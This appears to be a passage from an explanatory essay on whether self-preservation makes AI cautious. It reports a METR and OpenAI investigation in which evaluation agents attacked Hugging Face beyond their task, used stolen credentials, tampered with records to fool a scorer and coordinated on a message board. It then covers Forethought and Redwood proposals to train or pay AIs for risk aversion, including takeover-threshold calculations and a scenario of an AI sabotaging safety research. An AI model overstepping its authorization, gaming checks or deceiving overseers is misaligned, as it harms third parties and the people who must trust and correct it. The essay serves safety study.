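The agents knew that they were in an evaluation, but when METR's investigators read their reasoning, they found no case of an agent concluding that the attack on Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. Agents often recognized that it was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorized only the target server, and another justified going ahead with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". This counts against the suggestion in Fortune (2026) in July that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. It also means that the agents weren't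 making the mistake, described in the previous section, of attacking a real network in the belief that it was fake.

### Careful about the scorer, careless about people

Agents that were protecting themselves would probably have worried about how people would react. METR searched the records for signs of this and found that agents reasoned very often about getting around automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by humans. A few gave malicious files bland, misleading descriptions, and one picked the stolen account that looked most established. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

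At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale tampering in about 7% of the records. In every case METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer. They openly explained in their reasoning what they were doing and why, although a person or program with access to the full record could have read it.

The agents had guarded against a check that didn't exist and largely ignored the greater danger of being caught by people. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and began containing it the next day. It then deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. The weights still exist, but no instances of the model are running, which is much the kind of loss that premise 2 describes.

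In this case, hundreds of agents took the same risk together because they believed in the same imaginary scorer. This supports the point that an AI acts on the dangers it believes exist, and it shows how copies of one model can share a mistake.

METR's evidence doesn't show whether the agents would have been more careful if they had thought about deactivation. METR lists twelve searches of the full set of records for behavior such as deceiving humans, helping peers and tampering with records, but none for worries about shutdown, deletion or retraining. The agents may therefore have had such worries without anyone noticing. If they did, the worries rarely stopped them from joining the attack, because more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when it began took part.

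#### Gambling a score

The agents were reckless about some things, but some of them calculated the risks to their own scores quite carefully. These calculations are more natural evidence of their attitudes to risk than answers to a questionnaire.

One agent proposed leaving a program behind when it submitted its answer, to tell the other agents how the scorer worked. It later considered a version that would tamper with the scoring. It was more than 90% confident in its answer, and thought tampering could help in less than 5% of cases but might have a greater than 20% chance of spoiling its result. It dropped the tampering idea and deleted its program minutes before submitting. By its own estimates, tampering would have added at most 5 percentage points to its chance of passing and taken away about 18, so any agent that wanted to pass would have declined, whether or not it was risk-averse.

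Other agents had less to lose because they had seen the answer to their task by an illegitimate route and believed that the scorer would now fail them whatever they did. The agents called this being "poisoned". Under the decision rule, restraint was worth no more to a poisoned agent than failure, so its threshold was zero. The message board's organizers recruited poisoned agents, and agents with little working time left, for experiments that would probably ruin their chances but might teach the others something. One poisoned agent had a very large budget and hesitated to waste it. Under pressure from the others, it concluded "Sacrifice rational", reasoning that its own utility might already be near zero.

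Sotala's desperate AIs reason in much the same way, but they gamble with their existence, while these agents gambled with a test score. Some of these agents gave up their runs deliberately. One accepted a request to try something that might crash it beyond recovery. It never came back, and its peers soon warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. The group learned to be cautious about losing agents and useful working time, rather than about provoking people.

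A model that makes such sacrifices may still have had an interest in continuing. As the earlier table of copies, weights and goals suggests, an AI that cares about a goal loses little when one instance ends and others carry on. The agent that started the message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, so that the newcomer could take over its research. This fits Bostrom's "teleological threads" better than the idea of 1,200 separate individuals, each protecting itself. But the agents also helped others with different tasks, to their own detriment, and METR found very little explicit trading of favors. OpenAI thinks the agents helped each other partly because it had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool.

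#### Restraint without fear

A few agents held back, generally for ethical reasons. One recognized the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another found that it could shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the message board for permission to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. It dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get past security. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

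These agents' recorded reasoning was about harm to others and the limits of the task, not about what would happen to them if they were caught. Their behavior alone might look like the restraint that the self-preservation argument predicts, but their reasoning corresponds to the aversion to the means, *h*, in Carlsmith's framework. This aversion was weak in most agents, and METR found that ethical concerns only rarely limited what they did. Between 3 and 6 agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

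OpenAI attributes the attack mostly to training. It reviewed the research model's training and found that unintended shortcuts had sometimes earned a reward. For example, one agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program but gained access to the original and copied it, and training reinforced this. Over one training run, agents probed systems they weren't supposed to touch more and more often. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the message board. On this account, the model had learned to keep trying whatever might work, without considering its own safety.

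The same report gives reasons not to assume the model would behave this way everywhere. OpenAI had turned off several safeguards for the tests. When it later measured how often models tried to compromise systems outside their task, the software and instructions its customers use could cut the rate to less than a hundredth of its original level. This resembles the effect of clear instructions in the shutdown experiments. The improvement came from the software and instructions rather than from any concern the model had for itself.

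The agents' motives are also uncertain. The records were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about and may have described them too charitably. METR couldn't rule out deliberate deception either. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of its motives, so the absence of fear in that reasoning is only moderate evidence that fear played no role.

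METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of misbehavior across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also cites a UK AI Security Institute incident report on unsanctioned behavior during cyber tests, and notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. METR wants companies to log such cases and have independent researchers examine the worst ones, including what "motives" were behind them and how training produced those. Its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover how the agents' behavior arose in training, or whether they would have done something more harmful in different circumstances.

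## Training or paying an AI to be cautious

If wanting to survive doesn't make an AI cautious, developers might be able to make it cautious deliberately. In June 2026, the research organization Forethought published a detailed plan for this by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. Developers would train AIs to be risk-averse about money, computing power and other resources. They would also pay the AIs and, after some vetting, let them spend the money on whatever they wanted.

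The plan needs both risk aversion and payment. Without payment, a misaligned AI that gains nothing from restraint has a threshold of zero, however risk-averse it is. Payment alone would be far too expensive. An AI with the linear value *w* and an even chance of taking over the universe would hold back only if offered more than half of it, or about 98% if it thought people were only 51% likely to pay.

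### The price of cooperation

Forethought proposes aiming for AIs that value wealth according to

u(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*)

Here *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of what it expects to earn, and α measures how risk-averse it is. The value starts at 0 and approaches 1 as wealth grows. If α is 0.01, the first $100 gives the AI 63% of the maximum value, and $500 gives it more than 99%.

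In the paper's main example, this AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Failure would leave it with $0. People have promised it *x* dollars for cooperating, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay, and otherwise it gets $0. The smallest sufficient payment follows in four steps:

1. A successful rebellion brings so much wealth that its value is practically 1, so rebelling is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
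2. Cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)).
3. Cooperating is therefore better when 1 − e^(−0.01*x*) is above 0.5/0.51, which means that e^(−0.01*x*) is below 1/51.
4. Taking logarithms, 0.01*x* must be above ln 51, or about 3.932, so *x* must be above $393.18.

An offer of $394 is therefore enough. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, that equals a wage of about 10 cents a day.

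More generally, let *p* be the chance that a rebellion succeeds and *q* the chance that people pay, both as the AI sees them. The payment has to be more than

(1/α) × ln(*q* / (*q* − *p*))

The table rounds the results up.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of payment | Payment needed, α = 0.01 | Payment needed, α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | $11 | $104,000 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 | $811,000 |
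| 50% | 51% | $394 | $3.94 million |
| 50% | 50.1% | $622 | $6.22 million |
| 50% | 50% or less | no payment is enough | no payment is enough |

The AI in the last column would seem almost indifferent to risk in small gambles, valuing a certain $1,000 about as much as a 50% chance of $2,001. Yet it would give up a 50% chance of getting the universe for a 51% chance of about $4 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks companies could afford that for a system doing superhuman work, though the cost depends on what the AI counts as itself. If instances care only about their own pay, a thousand of them would cost over $1 million a day at this level of risk aversion, compared with about $100 a day when α is 0.01.

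### When no payment is enough

The plan works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, as the bottom row of the table shows. The same condition limited Salamon's deal with a boxed AI. In the decision rule, the AI's threshold is *q* multiplied by the value of the payment. That value can approach 1 but never reach it, so the threshold is always below *q*, however much people offer.

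An early AI system could easily think that people are more likely to pay it than a risky action is to succeed, since the action might fail or the situation might be a test. A very powerful AI might give itself a 98% chance of success, and people would then have to convince it that they were more than 98% likely to pay. Forethought accepts that the plan fails for AIs that are nearly certain of winning. It hopes that people will already have paid weaker AIs to help align the stronger ones.

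More risk aversion makes an AI cheaper to pay, but an extremely risk-averse AI would prefer a small, safe theft to honest work. Suppose it can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. If α, its level of risk aversion, is 0.01, it cooperates, because cooperation has an expected utility of 0.50 and theft only 0.09. Raising α to 0.1 brings theft to 0.63 and cooperation to 0.51, so it steals. Thefts like these wouldn't threaten humanity's existence, but they would make the AI a poor worker.

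### Deals with early misaligned AIs

Redwood Research uses a story set in 2028 to argue for deals with AIs. A company uses a model called CoCo-Q to write nearly all its software. CoCo-Q is misaligned and wants to take power, but it knows it has no reasonable chance, so it never tries. It mostly does its job and occasionally sabotages safety research in subtle ways. The company learns nothing about its goals and deploys a stronger model, CoCo-R, which does take over. CoCo-Q behaves much as the self-preservation argument predicts, but its restraint does not help people prepare for CoCo-R.

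In the proposed deal, the company would pay CoCo-Q to show how it is misaligned, stop its sabotage and report the security flaws it knows about. An AI isn't a legal person, so the money would go to a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. Most of it would stay invested until people could check whether the AI had done what it agreed to do.

Redwood Research focuses on AIs that have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI could help a later model gain control, but it would benefit only if the later model succeeded and either shared its goals or chose to reward it. Developers can make that less likely by changing the training data between models. This would make a deal more attractive to the AI, but in the waiting model it also gives an AI without a deal a reason to attack early.

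Even an AI that isn't risk-averse might accept payment. If an AI values resources linearly, has a 0.1% chance of taking over, and thinks people are 50% likely to pay, it should accept any offer above 0.2% of the universe. That is an enormous payment, but if the AI's help reduced the chance of a later takeover by five percentage points, people would still gain far more than they gave up. But they would have to make a promise about the distant future that the AI could believe.

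### Why an AI might not believe the offer

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, by Lukas Finnveden, points out that an AI is vulnerable because people control so much of what it sees. A developer who wants to find out whether a model is misaligned has a motive to promise it money for confessing and then not pay. Researchers also routinely lie to models in safety tests, so a model that has learned about these tests has good reason to doubt any offer.

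Paying an AI to be cautious conflicts with using fake opportunities to deter it. Suppose an AI would have a 90% chance of success in a real opportunity but thinks half of all opportunities are tests, which cuts its chance to 45%. If it also thinks half of all offers are fake, and that a real offer has an 85% chance of being paid, its chance of payment is 42.5% and no sum will be enough. If it could recognize real offers, $76 would be enough with α at 0.01. Developers therefore need a way to keep their promises separate from their tests.

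Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes one such method, which Finnveden proposed with two researchers from Forethought. AI companies would attach a credible "honest" tag to real offers and compensate AIs they had deceived for safety tests. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026), by Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, instead prioritizes deals that people can complete and check soon, so that the AI needn't rely on long-term promises.

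Small payments help because developers can make thousands of them and build up a record of paying. They also make it harder for outsiders to bribe the AI. A risk-averse AI that thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay it $394 will turn down a stranger's offer of the whole universe if it thinks the stranger is only 50% likely to pay.

Even an honest offer of payment may be a bad deal for the AI. Salib told Transformer that an AI that confesses invites its developers to modify it or keep it from being deployed. If premise 1 is true, the AI will count that as a loss, so a payment for confessing has to cover both that loss and the wages the AI could have earned by staying silent. Rewards for confession could also encourage the behavior that people want to prevent. A model offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might scheme more and save the evidence to collect more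 payments.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic made a real offer to Claude 3 Opus, which had misled researchers in an earlier experiment about tasks it objected to. They let it object openly and, in some versions, also offered up to $4,000 for causes it chose. According to Transformer, Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But the money had no more effect than the chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The result suggests that some models will accept a peaceful way to pursue their goals, but it is not evidence that payment makes them cooperate.

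### Checking that the AI keeps its side

Payment works best when people can tell good work from bad. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over, and proving a certain mathematical conjecture would help safety researchers enough to reduce that to 49%. Forethought calculates that an AI with the linear value would want almost 2% of the universe for the proof, while one with α at 0.01 would want $1.99. People can check a proof, but they can't easily check a plan for aligning a more powerful AI, so a misaligned AI could submit one that looked sound but helped it take over.

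Developers could postpone payment until they can judge the work. In the main example, the $394 would grow to about $633 if the AI had to wait five years. Developers could also audit a random part of the work in depth, or pay a different AI to find its flaws. These checks deter a risk-averse AI more than a reckless one, because a reckless AI values a small chance of gaining the universe more than any wage it might lose.

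It is also unclear which instances of a model a deal would bind, since developers might negotiate with one while thousands of others carried on as before. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the agreement so that every instance knows of it. Some models might also claim to be scheming just to get the money, so payment should depend on whether the AI could actually help.

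### Methods of training risk aversion

Developers could describe risk-averse behavior in the documents they use to train a model's character, or train the model on hypothetical choices. Forethought's more ambitious methods use real money. In one, the AI chooses between options such as $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. Developers reward the choice that fits the intended value of α, and the AI keeps its winnings.

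The other method adds payments to ordinary training tasks. If a task is scored from 0 to 1 and the AI receives −100 × ln(1 − score) dollars, an AI with α = 0.01 values the payment at an amount equal to the score. A score of 0.5 earns about $69, and a score of 0.99 earns about $461. An AI that maximized its expected dollars would gamble on near-perfect scores and score lower on average, so training would discourage maximizing expected dollars. But an AI that ignored the money and cared only about its score would do just as well as the risk-averse one.

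The proposed utility function has two features that help with training. First, adding the same amount of wealth to every option doesn't change the AI's choices, so developers can reward the right choice without knowing how rich the AI thinks it is. Second, an AI with this function that refuses a favorable bet also refuses any number of independent copies of it, whereas many risk-averse people would refuse one such bet but accept a hundred, because the wins and losses would tend to even out. A thousand instances of the AI would therefore have no reason to agree to gamble together.

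Risk aversion is also a broader target than full alignment. An AI that wants paperclips is acceptable under this plan as long as it values them in a way that makes it cautious. But an ambitious AI that already understood its training could choose the safe options until it had a real chance to rebel. Forethought concedes this, and hopes that developers can instill risk aversion before an AI can do this. One piece of evidence for this hope is that researchers needed only 32 examples to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles.

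### Experiments with trained caution

These methods can prevent a takeover attempt only if caution learned from small sums carries over to enormous ones. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, using a small model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it on low-stakes gambles, then described choices with astronomically high stakes. Before training, it chose the safe "Cooperate" option 2.45% of the time. This rose to about 65% after training on worked answers, 67% when some of the training questions had equally good options, and 46% after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

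This change is large, but it is a weak safeguard because an AI that cooperated with a probability of 67% at each of ten independent opportunities would cooperate at all ten only about 2% of the time. The choices were also hypothetical. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that four frontier models became more risk-averse as the stakes rose to $10 million, so larger models may start out more cautious.

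Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach risk aversion as part of a model's character. They wrote short first-person descriptions, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". One copy of the model had a description in its instructions and acted as a teacher. A second copy responded to open-ended situations without seeing the description, and training moved its responses closer to what the teacher would have written. The training situations did not include choices between two options with stated probabilities, which the researchers later used as a test.

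The two Gemma models nearly matched their teachers, while the two Qwen models improved much less on average. But when the question format changed, the best Qwen students chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46 to 57% for models trained directly on the original format. Statements about what the model is like worked better than rules about what to do.

The training had side effects. On questions that tested for excessive caution, the larger Gemma model refused gambles it should have accepted. All four models also showed a stronger preference for short-term reward, which could mean that delayed payments would have to be larger. In the waiting model, impatience also leads an AI to attack sooner. The trained models' expressed wish to survive rose in some cases and fell in others, so training a model to be careful with resources doesn't reliably change how much it values its own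 existence.

### Whether a cautious AI would be better for people

One commenter on Forethought's paper suggested that developers might want early AIs to be reckless. A reckless AI may attempt a takeover while it is still likely to fail, and people would take that far more seriously than a complicated confession that developers had paid for. Thornley replied that an AI would probably need more than a 1% chance of success before it tried, which is a lot of risk to accept for a warning. He suggested that anyone could test a paid AI by giving it $100 and telling it to donate the money to a certain charity. A misaligned AI that expected no punishment would spend the money on something else.

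The commenter still preferred risk-averse AIs on balance, but thought developers might react badly to such evidence. They might keep retraining a model until it stopped accepting deals, which could produce models that had worse motives and stayed quiet. An AI might also be too cautious to accept a deal. Thornley's test avoids part of this problem by giving the AI money before asking it to reveal anything, but a suspicious AI would still expect a trap.

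Risk aversion could itself be dangerous in an AI with certain goals. Forethought gives the example of an AI that cares only about human welfare and is extremely averse to the worst outcomes. It might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny added risk of a hellish future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule that future out. Paying the AI to follow such instructions helps only if it expects to receive and spend the payment even when the bad outcome happens. If it sees a 90% chance of being able to do so, it will tolerate instructions that make a catastrophe up to about ten times as likely, but some instructions could make a very unlikely catastrophe a thousand times as likely. The paper therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximizing welfare without constraints.

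Another commenter thought a misaligned, risk-averse AI might see people as an unpredictable danger to its plans and remove them once it was strong enough. Replying to a different critic, Thornley claimed that an AI with an assured salary worth $800 would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success was above 99.97%. But this treats the salary as certain. If the AI thought there was a 10% chance that people would stop paying, the threshold would fall to about 90%.

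That critic described the plan as a potentially good backup for AIs whose chance of taking over is below about 80%, if people can't pause development. Thornley also presents it as a failsafe in case ordinary alignment fails. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said they would be surprised if anything like current techniques made risk aversion carry over to superintelligence. Thornley answered that he was unsure too, but he thinks the chances are somewhat better for the weaker systems that come first.
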